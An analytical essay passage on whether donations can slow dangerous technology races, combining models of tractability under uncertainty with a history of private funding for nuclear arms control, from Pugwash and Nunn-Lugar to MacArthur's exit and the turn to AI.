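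Where the range of possible costs lies can matter more than how wide it is. If the lower bound is $2 billion, the gift adds nothing, because $501 million would not be enough. It also adds nothing if the upper bound is $400 million, because the other donors will solve the problem without it.

The method doesn't supply a value for p, so 0.3 is an assumption. Someone who thinks great powers never accept limits on a decisive technology might put it at 0.003, and the arithmetic can't settle that disagreement. It also leaves open how many lives a 1 in 11,500 chance would save per dollar, and whether anyone should act on such odds.

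### The trouble with best guesses

An estimate of tractability should use the whole spread of beliefs about D, because a single best guess can mislead. Suppose the world will spend $500 million on a problem and experts think $600 million would be enough. Another $100 million would be certain to turn failure into success only if the experts know D. If their guess is the middle of a box whose bounds differ by a factor of 1,000, the extra $100 million raises the chance of success by 2.6 percentage points, even if the problem certainly has a solution.

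A best guess can also make a useful gift look worthless. If the experts' best guess is $5 billion, another $100 million seems pointless because total spending would still fall far short. But a box of the same width around $5 billion also includes $500 million, so the extra money again adds 2.6 points. Someone who is very unsure should expect that the gift won't decide the outcome but won't be wasted either.

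Multiplying average importance by average tractability can also mislead when the two depend on each other. Suppose two governments are equally likely to be bitter enemies or fairly friendly. If they are enemies, an agreement is worth $1,000 billion, but a gift has a one in a million chance of securing it. If they are friendly, an agreement is worth $10 billion and the chance is one in 1,000. The gift is worth $1 million in the first case and $10 million in the second, so its expected value is $5.5 million. Multiplying the average value of an agreement by the average chance of success gives about $253 million, which is about 46 times the correct figure.

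These numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably common in technology races, because agreements tend to matter most between the rivals who are least willing to make them. A donor should therefore estimate the value separately for each state of the world before averaging.

### Could a race be a thousand times less tractable than other problems?

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa (2022) argues that tractability varies much less than people suppose. His baseline is a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved if resources double. The box model gives the same chance for a solvable problem whose bounds differ by a factor of 1,000. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10 per cent chance. Kwa thinks humanity could do much better than this on most solvable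 problems, including starting a colony on Mars. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and important problems that easy rarely stay unsolved.

If he is right, people should be slower to dismiss large problems. Someone who grants that preventing a dangerous race matters 300 times as much as another cause, but says it may be 100 times less tractable, is making a strong claim and should be able to explain it.

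Kwa allows for several explanations. The problem may be insoluble even in theory, or nobody may have a plan for solving it, which is one reason physicists don't work on teleportation. The returns may also not be logarithmic. Clearing a pile of rubbish, for example, costs about the same per tonne from beginning to end, so the relevant measure is the share of the problem solved by each dollar rather than by each doubling of resources.

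The discussion under Kwa's essay adds to these exceptions. Cotton-Barratt describes logarithmic returns as an ignorance prior, a starting belief for people who know almost nothing about a problem, which they should drop once they know more. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but going from $1 million to $2 million obviously would not produce one and distribute it to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might. Another reader warned that extreme neglect can be a bad sign, after looking into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause and finding no organisations to fund.

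In the illustrative example, where p = 0.3 and the factor is 1,000, a doubling adds 3 per cent, which is within Kwa's range of 1 to 100 per cent per doubling. At p = 0.003 it adds 0.03 per cent, far below the range, but this doesn't contradict Kwa, because he is writing about problems that have a solution. His argument is therefore a good reply to someone who thinks slowing a race is possible but absurdly expensive, but not to someone who thinks it can't be done.

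It is physically possible for two governments to agree to limit an arms race, so the problem easily passes Kwa's first test. It is less clear whether anyone has a plan of attack. There are proposals for how inspectors might verify limits on AI, but they don't amount to a plan for making a reluctant leader want an agreement.

### When the outcome may already be settled

*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought about whether humanity will achieve a very good future, opens with an example that gives another way to look at this uncertainty. A campaigner gives a city council bill even odds of passing. In one case, the councillors are undecided. In the other, the mayor has made a decision that most councillors will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know what it is. Although the odds are the same, lobbying councillors is much more likely to change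 the result in the first case.

In Forethought's model, the outcome has an unknown underlying probability q. One unit of effort changes the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), by a fixed amount α. The resulting gain in probability, which Forethought calls movability, is αq(1 − q). It is greatest when q is 0.5 and close to zero when q is near 0 or 1.

A donor has to average this over all the values that q might have. The average of q(1 − q) is the average of q minus the average of q². If m is the mean of q, the average of q² is m² plus the variance, which measures how widely the donor's beliefs are spread. The expected movability is therefore

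α × [m(1 − m) − variance].

All the beliefs in the table below have a mean of 0.5, so a donor who reported only the overall odds would describe them identically.

| What the donor believes about q | Variance | Movability ÷ α | Loss from uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0 | 0.25 | none |
| Anything from 0 to 100%, equally likely | 0.083 | 0.167 | 33% |
| Either 10% or 90% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 64% |
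| Either 1% or 99% | 0.240 | 0.0099 | 96% |
| Either 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.249 | 0.0010 | 99.6% |

Suppose a gift raises the log-odds of success by 0.001. If q is exactly 50 per cent, the gift adds a 1 in 4,000 chance. If success is either nearly hopeless or nearly certain, as in the fourth row, it adds about 1 in 101,000.

The loss is large only when the extremes are very far apart. Forethought estimates a loss of about 60 per cent for its own subject, and its author finds it striking how small the losses are even when an outcome looks almost predetermined. When estimates of a gift's value differ by factors of 100 or more, a 60 per cent loss doesn't change much.

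A race between two governments could easily be like the council with the stubborn mayor. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reassurance helps only if leaders fear a catastrophe enough to hesitate, but not so much that they would pause without it. A donor who doesn't know what the leaders think should allow for a good chance that they have already decided.

Applying Forethought's 60 per cent penalty to the 1 in 11,500 as well would be a mistake, though, because it would count the same uncertainty twice. In the box model, the outcome is already settled unless D is between $500 million and $501 million, and 1 in 11,500 is the chance that it is.

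The formula also leaves α unknown. Forethought points out that α differs enormously between problems, and that the formula holds only if α doesn't depend on q. In an arms race, α may depend on q, because a dialogue could influence two governments more if they already lean towards an agreement. The model is therefore better for comparing beliefs about one problem than for predicting what a particular donation will achieve.

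### What failed attempts teach

Governments and donors have tried many times to restrain dangerous technologies, often without success. In the box model, these failures show only that D is higher than the amount spent so far, so they can make the problem less likely to be soluble while making the next doubling of spending more likely to solve it. If a box runs from $1 million to $1 billion and there is a 30 per cent chance that D is inside it, the first doubling has a 3.0 per cent chance of success. After $32 million without success, the chance that the problem is soluble has dropped to 18 per cent. But about half of the box's doublings have now been ruled out, so if the problem is soluble, the next doubling is more likely to solve it, and its overall chance of success rises to 3.5 per cent.

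So failure hardly matters until spending reaches the end of the box, though each new doubling costs more than the last. This seems to give failure too little weight. A failed attempt might mean that the problem is hard or that people approached it in the wrong way, and the box model doesn't distinguish between these.

Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, separates two things a solver doesn't know, which are whether an approach is valid and whether the problem is easy or hard. In his model, the solver can spend resources at any time to think up a new approach. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy.

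If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to work on each approach for a fixed amount of time, then drop it and never return. When the difficulty is unknown, it makes sense to go back to old approaches. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75 per cent chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach works twice as fast if the problem is easy. After the solver has worked on the first approach for 1.06 units of time without success, the chance that it is valid has fallen to 41 per cent by Wu's formulas, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60 per cent.

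The solver tries a second approach for the same length of time, and that fails too. The chance that the problem is hard rises to 69 per cent. This makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach, since a valid approach to a hard problem could easily have taken longer, and the chance that the first approach was valid goes back up to 43 per cent. The rise is small, and the first approach is no more likely to succeed quickly than before, but it becomes relatively more attractive because a new approach now looks less promising. The solver divides its time between the first two approaches for a while before trying a third.

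This gives donors a reason not to reject an old method after one failure. If unofficial dialogue failed to produce an agreement and a public campaign then failed too, the campaign's failure is some evidence that dialogue needed more time.

Whether the solver should ever stop looking for new approaches depends on what "hard" means. If a hard problem just takes longer to solve, Wu shows that the solver never stops for good. After enough failure on the existing approaches, the solver concludes that they were all flawed. Work on a flawed approach reveals nothing about difficulty, so the solver's view of the problem gradually returns to what it was at the start, and a new approach becomes worth trying. But if hard means impossible, the solver looks for only a limited number of new approaches.

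How fast a donor should lose hope in the second case depends on how likely each failed approach was to be valid. Suppose again that the problem has a 30 per cent chance of being soluble, and that people try each approach for long enough that a valid one would almost certainly have worked. If each approach had a 50 per cent chance of being valid in the event that the problem is soluble, one failure lowers the chance of solubility from 30 per cent to 18, two lower it to 10, and five lower it to 1.3. If each approach had only a 10 per cent chance, five failures lower the chance of solubility only to 20 per cent.

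Ted Greenwood's remark that no arms control agreement had held back a technology the United States wanted and could develop is strong evidence that the problem is hard if several of those agreements were serious attempts to hold one back. It is much weaker evidence if most were narrow agreements that nobody expected to have that effect, or if governments abandoned them early. A list of failures without these details is little help in estimating p.

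Wu also considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur to solve the problem. The entrepreneur bears the cost of developing new approaches but gets only part of the reward for success, so he spends too long on each approach and tries too few. A donor who funds a think tank may have a similar problem. The staff can organise another round of a familiar dialogue more easily than they can design something new, and the donor may not be able to tell which is better.

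### Does a race fit these models?

Trying to slow a technology race can provoke opposition that makes the task harder, which doesn't happen when someone tries to prove a mathematical conjecture. Companies that expect to profit from the technology can lobby against limits, and officials who distrust the rival can argue against talks. Suppose that every dollar the donor gives leads opponents to spend enough to raise D by 50 cents. The $1 million gift is then worth only $500,000 of progress, and the chance in the main example falls from 1 in 11,500 to 1 in 23,000. If opponents raise D by a full dollar for each dollar given, the gift achieves nothing, and if they raise it by more, the gift does harm.

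Neither the box model nor Wu's includes such reactions. Wu lists competition, problems that change as people work on them, and strategic responses as subjects for future research. Leaving them out is a serious gap for anyone applying either model to a public campaign, though it matters less for technical work that opponents haven't noticed or don't mind.

Solutions to political problems can also be temporary. Once someone has a working design for a fusion reactor, the knowledge lasts, so getting it a year sooner gives the world an extra year of benefit. But if a gift makes a ten-year agreement start a year early, the agreement may also end a year early, and then the gift achieves nothing unless the year gained was more dangerous than the year lost. President Biden's executive order on AI safety lasted less than a year and a half. A donor who uses the fusion formula for a policy like that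 should replace B with a much smaller value.

On the other hand, an arms race offers many chances for partial success, such as an agreement to give warning of accidents. In another essay in the same series, Cotton-Barratt considers areas with many separate problems, such as a research field or lobbying for a range of policies. If the difficulties of these problems are spread over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of resources solves problems worth about the same in total, so the actual returns are roughly logarithmic, as well as the expected returns.

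In one of his examples, an area has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, and people work on all of them at once. The first 200 units of resources solve 16 problems, and the first 1,000 solve 58. At 1,000 units, an extra unit achieves about a quarter of what it did at 200, while a logarithmic rule would predict a fifth.

If the illustrative race consists of many small solvable problems, with difficulties spread over a factor of 1,000, a $1 million gift that raises total spending from $500 million to $501 million achieves about 0.03 per cent of the total possible benefit. If the race is a single solvable problem, the same gift provides about a 1 in 3,500 chance of achieving all of it. The expected value is the same, but in the first case the donor can be fairly confident of doing a little good.

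However, the assumptions behind this are doubtful for arms races. Cotton-Barratt requires that easy problems be about as valuable as hard ones, and that no single success be worth far more than the rest. In an arms race, the easy agreements are probably less valuable, because governments sign most readily when they have little to give up. One enforceable limit on the most dangerous systems might be worth more than every hotline and joint statement together. When one success is worth far more than the rest, he recommends the single-problem model, or perhaps a hybrid of the two.

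Different gifts to the same cause may therefore need different models. The box model fits research into how an inspector could check a data centre without learning its secrets fairly well, because the answer should remain useful even if the first agreement to use it collapses. Persuading two governments to allow the inspections is closer to the council vote, and a donor who pays for that should first try to find out whether those in power have already decided.

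## What did donors achieve in the nuclear arms race?

Private donors have funded efforts to slow the nuclear arms race since the 1950s. No other technology race has such a long record of private funding, so this one should give some idea of whether such gifts achieve anything. People who think they do usually cite the Pugwash conferences, a 1986 experiment with seismometers in Kazakhstan, and the American programme that secured Soviet weapons after 1991. Sceptics tend to cite the MacArthur Foundation, which spent $100 million trying to end the production of bomb material and then left the field.

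### Pugwash and the test ban

In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The meeting became the first in a regular series, where scientists discussed arms control in private and could then tell their governments what they had heard.

Some of the better evidence of their influence comes from a Soviet source. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (2023) quotes a 1972 draft report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant. Millionshchikov credits Pugwash proposals with a part in six agreements, including the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union later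 broke. He wasn't writing for the public, so he had no need to flatter his Western colleagues. But he was describing his own project to his superiors, which gave him a reason to exaggerate its success.

The scientists had at least a plausible route to influencing policy. Henry Kissinger, Thomas Schelling, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner took part in a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960, and by 1961 Bundy and Wiesner were advising President Kennedy in the White House.

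The test ban had other causes, though. Khrushchev had stopped Soviet tests for a time in 1958, and President Eisenhower stopped American tests five months later. In 1960 Khrushchev remarked that missiles, unlike cucumbers, can't be eaten, and that a country needs only so many. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 then frightened both sides. Evangelista lists general influences on Soviet–American cooperation, including the cost of the arms race, Soviet memories of the Second World War and public protest in the United States.

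A document showing that a leader changed his mind because of a Pugwash paper would help settle the matter, but one may not exist. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), notes on a conversation with Evangelista, records that the Soviet archives contain less than one might hope. Conferences are cheap, so even a small contribution to the test ban could have justified their cost, but nobody has shown how large their contribution was.

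### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The 1963 treaty exempted underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to check them. Some Americans claimed that the Soviets could muffle an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge, deep cavern. The Soviets feared the many on-site inspections that the United States demanded. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, the physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call the muffling claim exaggerated and describe how private groups tackled the problem of verification two decades later.

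In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests without waiting for the United States, and President Reagan declined to join him. That October, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, told Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen that the Soviet Union would let foreigners put seismometers around its main test site. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already working on a similar plan. In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up stations around the test sites in both countries, and American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July.

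They brought instruments that could record higher frequencies than seismologists normally use for earthquakes. Higher frequencies can reveal a small nuclear test that an earthquake would otherwise hide. In a Norwegian recording from 1979, a distant earthquake is the main signal between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a Soviet test of only half a kiloton stands out as a sharp peak between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

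The Carnegie, MacArthur and W. Alton Jones foundations supported the NRDC's work on verification, according to Jane Wales, a former Carnegie programme officer quoted in the historian Benjamin Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013). Von Hippel and his co-authors don't say what the project cost.

There is quite a good case that neither government would have set up the stations themselves without a private group. Velikhov, Cochran and the seismologist Charles Archambeau had all been thinking along similar lines, but somebody on the American side had to sign an agreement and buy the equipment, and the Reagan administration had no interest in doing so. In June 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* reported that the government did not openly oppose the project but doubted that it would lead to a test ban. The NRDC's chairman had contacts in the administration who helped to speed up the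 permits.

The effects of the stations are harder to determine. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to suspend American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets also held back. Von Hippel and colleagues attribute this partly to the Soviet display of openness. The vote came only weeks after the seismologists arrived, so any effect probably came from the Soviets' decision to let them in rather than from their data. Many Americans already wanted a halt, and about a million had gathered in New York in June 1982 to support a nuclear freeze.

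The Senate took another six years to agree, and the collapse of the Soviet Union in the meantime probably did more to change senators' votes than the three seismic stations did. President Bush signed a testing moratorium into law in October 1992. The law also required negotiations on a complete ban, which produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty is still not in force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Von Hippel and his co-authors say that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998, although both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small tests.

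The same network of scientists also corrected a few overestimates of Soviet weapons, like the one behind the missile gap. A Pentagon publication had described a site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan as part of a secret Soviet programme to develop laser defences against missiles. Velikhov took an American group there in 1989, and they found only low-powered lasers. The operators said they had not even managed to detect a reflection from a satellite with a special reflector.

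One result is unusually easy to trace. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, which the NRDC helped to organise, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet deputy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, that his country dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads, brought in roughly $17 billion, and supplied about half the fuel for American reactors over two decades. The deal might have happened without the workshop, since Neff might have found another way to reach Mikhailov and soon published the idea in the *New York Times*. But the causal chain from the workshop to the deal is still much shorter than the one from Kazakhstan to the test ban.

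Other good ideas from the network have not been put into practice. One member showed that measuring trace elements in a reactor's graphite gives an estimate of how much plutonium the reactor has ever made. An American government laboratory confirmed that the method works, but no arms agreement has yet used it.

### The Nunn-Lugar law

The best-documented case concerns a law that Congress passed in late 1991. After a failed coup that August, the Soviet Union began to break up, with some 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending defence money on humanitarian aid and on helping the Soviets secure and dismantle weapons. The White House gave little support, many members of Congress saw the plan as foreign aid, and the two men withdrew it in mid-November.

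On 19 November, six days after the withdrawal, David Hamburg, the president of the Carnegie Corporation, brought several researchers to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. One was Ashton Carter of Harvard, who had just finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how control of the arsenal might break down. Carter and the senators' staff began drafting a new bill that day. Two days later, Carter repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the bill 86 to 8 before the end of the month, and President Bush signed it on 12 December.

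Carnegie had paid for Carter's study. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation had given $5 million over five years to the Brookings Institution, where researchers were working out how the two countries could jointly reduce their arsenals. The senators who met over breakfast settled on $500 million for a programme to destroy weapons. By 2009, according to figures Soskis cites, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads, 768 ICBMs, 155 bombers and 32 nuclear submarines.

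Supporters of the foundations treat the failed Nunn-Aspin plan as a kind of control, because Congress rejected it, senators then heard the research, and Congress passed a similar bill within weeks. Nunn and Lugar called this the most abrupt change of opinion they had known in the Senate.

But other things changed in those weeks. Lugar's support made the plan bipartisan, and the new version concentrated on weapons. Mikhailov and two Soviet analysts came to Washington and described the danger themselves. In a dissertation that Soskis summarises, Sara Kutchesfahani credits these visitors more than anyone else with conveying a sense of crisis. Nunn had worried about the arsenal since his visit to Moscow that summer, and his staff and Lugar's were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived.

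Soskis concludes that a similar law might have passed without the foundations, but almost certainly more slowly, and he thinks the delay would have mattered because the Soviet Union was about to collapse. This seems about right. Suppose, for illustration, that the research raised the chance of a law that year from 60 to 70 per cent. The foundations would then have caused an expected $50 million of government spending on securing weapons, with grants that probably totalled several million dollars and paid for other work too. They also helped to prepare Carter and his colleague William Perry, who ran the programme after taking senior posts at the Pentagon under President Clinton.

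Donors' own accounts of the episode should be read with some care. The MacArthur Foundation's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* dates the conversations that laid the basis for the programme to "around 1992", after President Bush had signed the law. Conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014) credit the Ford Foundation as well as MacArthur and Carnegie, while Wales names W. Alton Jones as an early supporter of the Brookings research.

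Nunn-Lugar is also an odd example of slowing a race, because the race was over. The Soviet government was asking for help getting rid of weapons it could barely guard. The episode is good evidence that donors can help governments clean up after a race, but much weaker evidence that they can persuade two determined rivals to stop.

### Did any agreement hold back a weapon?

The main reason to doubt this whole record is Ted Greenwood's claim that no agreement had stopped a technology the United States wanted and could build. He allowed a partial exception for the Soviet side. According to the passage the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, the 1979 SALT II agreement may have held back Soviet programmes by limiting the number of separately aimed warheads on existing missiles. In 1987 he added that the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles was arguably more significant, but it too stopped only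 one use of a known technology.

This fits most of the cases above. The 1963 treaty moved tests underground, where weapons designers could continue their work. Neff's deal and the Nunn-Lugar programme disposed of old weapons and material but didn't stop anyone from inventing new weapons.

The best counterexample to Greenwood's claim came after he wrote. In 1992 the United States could still carry out nuclear tests, and Congress forced the government to stop. Greenwood could fairly reply that this was an American law and not an agreement. He could also reply that "the United States" no longer wanted to test once Congress had voted, but that would make his claim true almost by definition, because a country never accepts a limit unless somebody with enough power in it has decided to.

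A donor may also care less than Greenwood did about restraining technology. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War and nearly 16,000 in 2015, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. Most of that reduction followed treaties and unilateral cuts that did not restrict weapons research. A war with 16,000 weapons could still be catastrophic, but having fewer weapons reduces the chances of theft or accident. This is less reassuring in a race where developing the technology at all is the danger, because restraining the technology is then what matters.

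### The grants nobody remembers

Nunn-Lugar is well known because it worked. A donor who looks only at famous cases will overestimate what the next gift is likely to achieve, because those cases exclude the grants that achieved little, such as one for a 1987 workshop whose papers nobody read.

The size of the error depends on how much of MacArthur's spending a donor counts. MacArthur spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades before its last big programme. It looks 92 times as effective if a donor divides the benefits of Nunn-Lugar by the $5 million Brookings grant instead of the full $460 million. Neither figure is right. Dividing by $5 million leaves out everything that failed, while dividing by $460 million leaves out the benefits of any other grants that succeeded and includes the cost of grants made after Nunn-Lugar passed in 1991.

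Michael Krepon argues in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that there is also a bias in the other direction. People judge by what happens, but success in arms control is often a war or a theft that doesn't happen, and nobody writes its history. He is right, so a lack of visible results doesn't prove failure. But his argument doesn't show that donors prevented anything, since there might have been no nuclear war even without their grants. Krepon, who calls philanthropy central to arms control, wrote a book on the subject with MacArthur's help.

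It would be better to choose a programme before knowing how it turned out, and then follow every grant in it. MacArthur's last nuclear programme comes close to this, because the foundation set its goals in advance and paid outsiders to check its progress toward them.

### MacArthur's big bet

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation made nuclear weapons one of its "Big Bets", time-limited programmes meant to bring about large changes. The goal was to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed to make a bomb, and eliminate existing stockpiles. MacArthur hoped for a stable set of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030. Between October 2014 and June 2020 it made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations, an average of about $442,000 per grant.

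The programme had barely started when Donald Trump won the 2016 election. The foundation feared for the existing treaties and in 2017 shifted more of its money towards defending them. The United States then left the nuclear deal with Iran, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights.

ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), the evaluation the foundation commissioned, classes gains as palliative if they slow a decline, stabilising if they keep things as they are, and transformative if they improve matters. The evaluators found that grantees had produced many credible proposals and kept useful conversations going, but that most gains in defending the treaties were palliative. They also found that progress so far did not make the main goal likely.

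The body of the report shows how hard it was to tell what the money did. MacArthur paid for 18 fellows to work on nuclear policy in Congress. In the 2019–20 Congress, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. ORS Impact describes this only as a correlation, and a senator who already cares about nuclear weapons is more likely to want a fellow who knows about them. The number of legislators who regularly discussed nuclear issues online rose from 17 to 27 between 2016 and 2019, but most of them did not support the principles the programme was defending.

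Grantees also ran unofficial talks with Russians, Iranians and North Koreans. A representative of the American military's nuclear command asked for one of the talks with Russians, and some of the talks with Iranians and North Koreans carried unofficial messages from the US government. Officials valued the unofficial talks, but ORS Impact found that they had not made the official ones more productive, because the decisions lay with a few leaders whom grantees could not reach. One grantee said it was better for the Iran deal to collapse slowly than quickly.

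The clearest successes concerned particular stocks of material.

| Grantees' aim | What happened | What remained undone |
|---|---|---|
| Close an unfinished plant in South Carolina that would turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel | The government closed it in 2018 | Congress then funded work on new bomb cores at the same site |
| Run American naval submarines on uranium that is less useful for bombs | Congress gave $5 million a year for research from 2016, rising to $10 million in 2019 | Naval officials resisted the change |
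| Shrink Japan's plutonium stockpile | Japan's government acknowledged the need in 2018 and adopted some of a grantee's proposals | Japan still planned to produce more |

ORS Impact also counts work on long-term storage in Finland. In the South Carolina case, officials confirmed that grantees had shaped the debate. But the plant's projected cost had already risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, and a project that far over budget attracts opposition even without foundation funding. About $4 billion had been spent by 2014, leaving $26 billion. Even if the grantees raised the chance of closure by only one percentage point, they saved taxpayers an expected $260 million, minus a share of the cost of disposing of the plutonium another way. That is more than the whole programme cost, but it doesn't show that nuclear war became less likely.

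In each case, somebody in government was already facing a decision. Grantees could rarely get governments to consider a question they weren't already considering. A proposed worldwide treaty to end production of bomb material stalled at the UN, and a regional moratorium on enriched uranium in Latin America never reached formal negotiations. ORS Impact thought civil society could do little about what had stalled the treaty.

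### Did MacArthur have good reason to leave?

The foundation reviewed its strategy in late 2020 and decided to end its nuclear work earlier than planned. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had received MacArthur money, has described how this happened. John Palfrey, the foundation's new president, was reviewing all its programmes. Its lead nuclear officer left for another foundation at about the same time, and the board had lost much of its nuclear expertise, so by mid-2020 nobody was left to argue for nuclear grants. The evaluation had found real achievements, but also that the foundation's target was out of reach. Rohlfing says the foundation could have tried a different nuclear strategy, but it dropped the subject in favour of climate and social justice and never explained why.

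She was not inside the foundation and says she can't speak for it. But if her account is correct, the evaluation was only part of the reason for the exit, and other donors should not read the exit as an expert verdict that nuclear grants don't work. The MacArthur Foundation itself warns in its summary of the evaluation that applying the findings to the wider field is a misuse of them.

A missed target is fairly weak evidence of what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a nuclear war would have risen from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent without grants, but rose only to 1.4 per cent with them. The grants did as much good as if they had cut the risk from 1.0 to 0.9 per cent in calmer times, but an evaluator who checked only whether the world had become safer would report failure. Palliative gains are worth as much per unit of risk as transformative ones,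 although they may not last as long.

A missed deadline, like the failure of a long-shot approach, is also weak evidence that a problem is insoluble. A test like MacArthur's would have ruled out some of the best earlier grants. In 1983 Carnegie began funding studies of how to avoid nuclear war, and nobody looking at that programme in 1989 could have seen how it would lead to a law about securing the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. The research was useful because experts had it ready when the chance came. The weakness of this argument is that a donor could use it to defend any programme, however bad. The possibility of an unexpected opportunity is a reason to keep some experts employed, but it doesn't help a donor decide how many.

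ORS Impact's findings also make a better case for leaving than the missed date does. Besides saying that 2025 was too soon, it said it was unclear whether the current mix of grants could stop the treaties from weakening further "on any other timeline". It found little to connect the grantees' reports and meetings with leaders' decisions, and it observed that grantees mostly didn't coordinate closely with one another, as they probably needed to. These findings gave the foundation good reason to change its strategy. Whether it should have left the subject depends on what else it could have funded, and by Rohlfing's account it never published that comparison. The decision might have been right, but the public reasons don't show that it was.

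The timing was unlucky in any case. ORS Impact had worried that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, would lapse in early 2021. A new president took office that January, and the two countries extended the treaty within weeks.

### What the exit did to the field

The MacArthur Foundation made about $30 million in final grants to ease its departure. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) rates the four main parts of this programme as showing no, some, mixed or good progress.

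| Purpose | Money | Grantees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | mixed |
| Challenge the theory of deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | some |
| Make nuclear power safer as it expands to fight climate change | $3.1 million | 5 | some |
| Keep the main organisations going | $12.8 million | 10 | good |

The evaluation gave the good rating to the part that helped organisations look for other donors. Nearly half of them found some replacement money, though most still worried about keeping up their work. The evaluation also reports that some of the women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave it, partly because money was short. None of the four ratings measures whether nuclear war became less likely, so they can't show whether the closing grants did more good than the earlier ones.

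Rohlfing reports that MacArthur estimated it had supplied about 45 per cent of philanthropic money for nuclear work. Todd (2024) says in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* that MacArthur's exit cut the total from $50 million to $30 million a year. If returns are logarithmic, as in the box model, the next dollar does about 1.7 times as much good at $30 million as at $50 million, so one donor's exit can be a reason for another to give.

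There are two reasons to doubt this figure. First, if governments spend, say, $4 billion a year on the same problems, a loss of $20 million cuts the total by only half of 1 per cent and hardly raises the value of the next dollar. The argument then depends on whether private groups do things that governments can't, as the NRDC did in 1986. Second, a shrinking field may lose the specialists who make a grant useful. A donor who arrives after they have found other jobs would have to pay more to rebuild their contacts.

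### From the Soviet Union to China, and from bombs to AI

Most of the successes depended on conditions that may not return. Velikhov could take an idea from a workshop to Gorbachev, and few other Westerners were talking to Soviet officials. Evangelista points out that contacts between Americans and Chinese are far more common, so a meeting of scientists is less unusual. China's economy has also been growing relative to America's, whereas the Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s and its leaders had a strong reason to save money. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could overrule their own security officials. A donor who hopes to repeat the success of 1986 should probably look into both questions before funding similar meetings.

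Palfrey, who was president of MacArthur when it left nuclear work, has since called on philanthropy to counter the AI race. In an anthology essay on the subject, he argues that foundations favour patience and collaboration, and that great powers should do the same. He cites the Global Methane Hub, which foundations backed with hundreds of millions of dollars, and Current AI, a $400 million venture that MacArthur, other foundations, governments and companies launched in Paris in February 2025.

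Moving from work against one arms race to work against another could be consistent. AI policy is younger than nuclear policy, and a grant may achieve more where governments have not yet settled their positions. But the essay doesn't make that comparison, and it omits the foundation's own forty years of nuclear grants. Its historical examples come from climate change, where countries disagree about who should pay but don't usually see a rival's emissions cuts as a military threat. Foundations can cooperate because none of them fears being conquered by another. The nuclear grants are a better guide to what donors can achieve when both sides are afraid, and the best of those grants paid for something specific that a government was nearly ready to use.

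## Can a donation make a race worse?

A donation might make a race faster or more dangerous by alarming governments, restraining only the more careful side, strengthening a competitor, or turning half a country against a sensible policy. Most of the people harmed would have had no say in the donation, whereas a donation that achieves nothing wastes only the donor's money.

### Talking about the race

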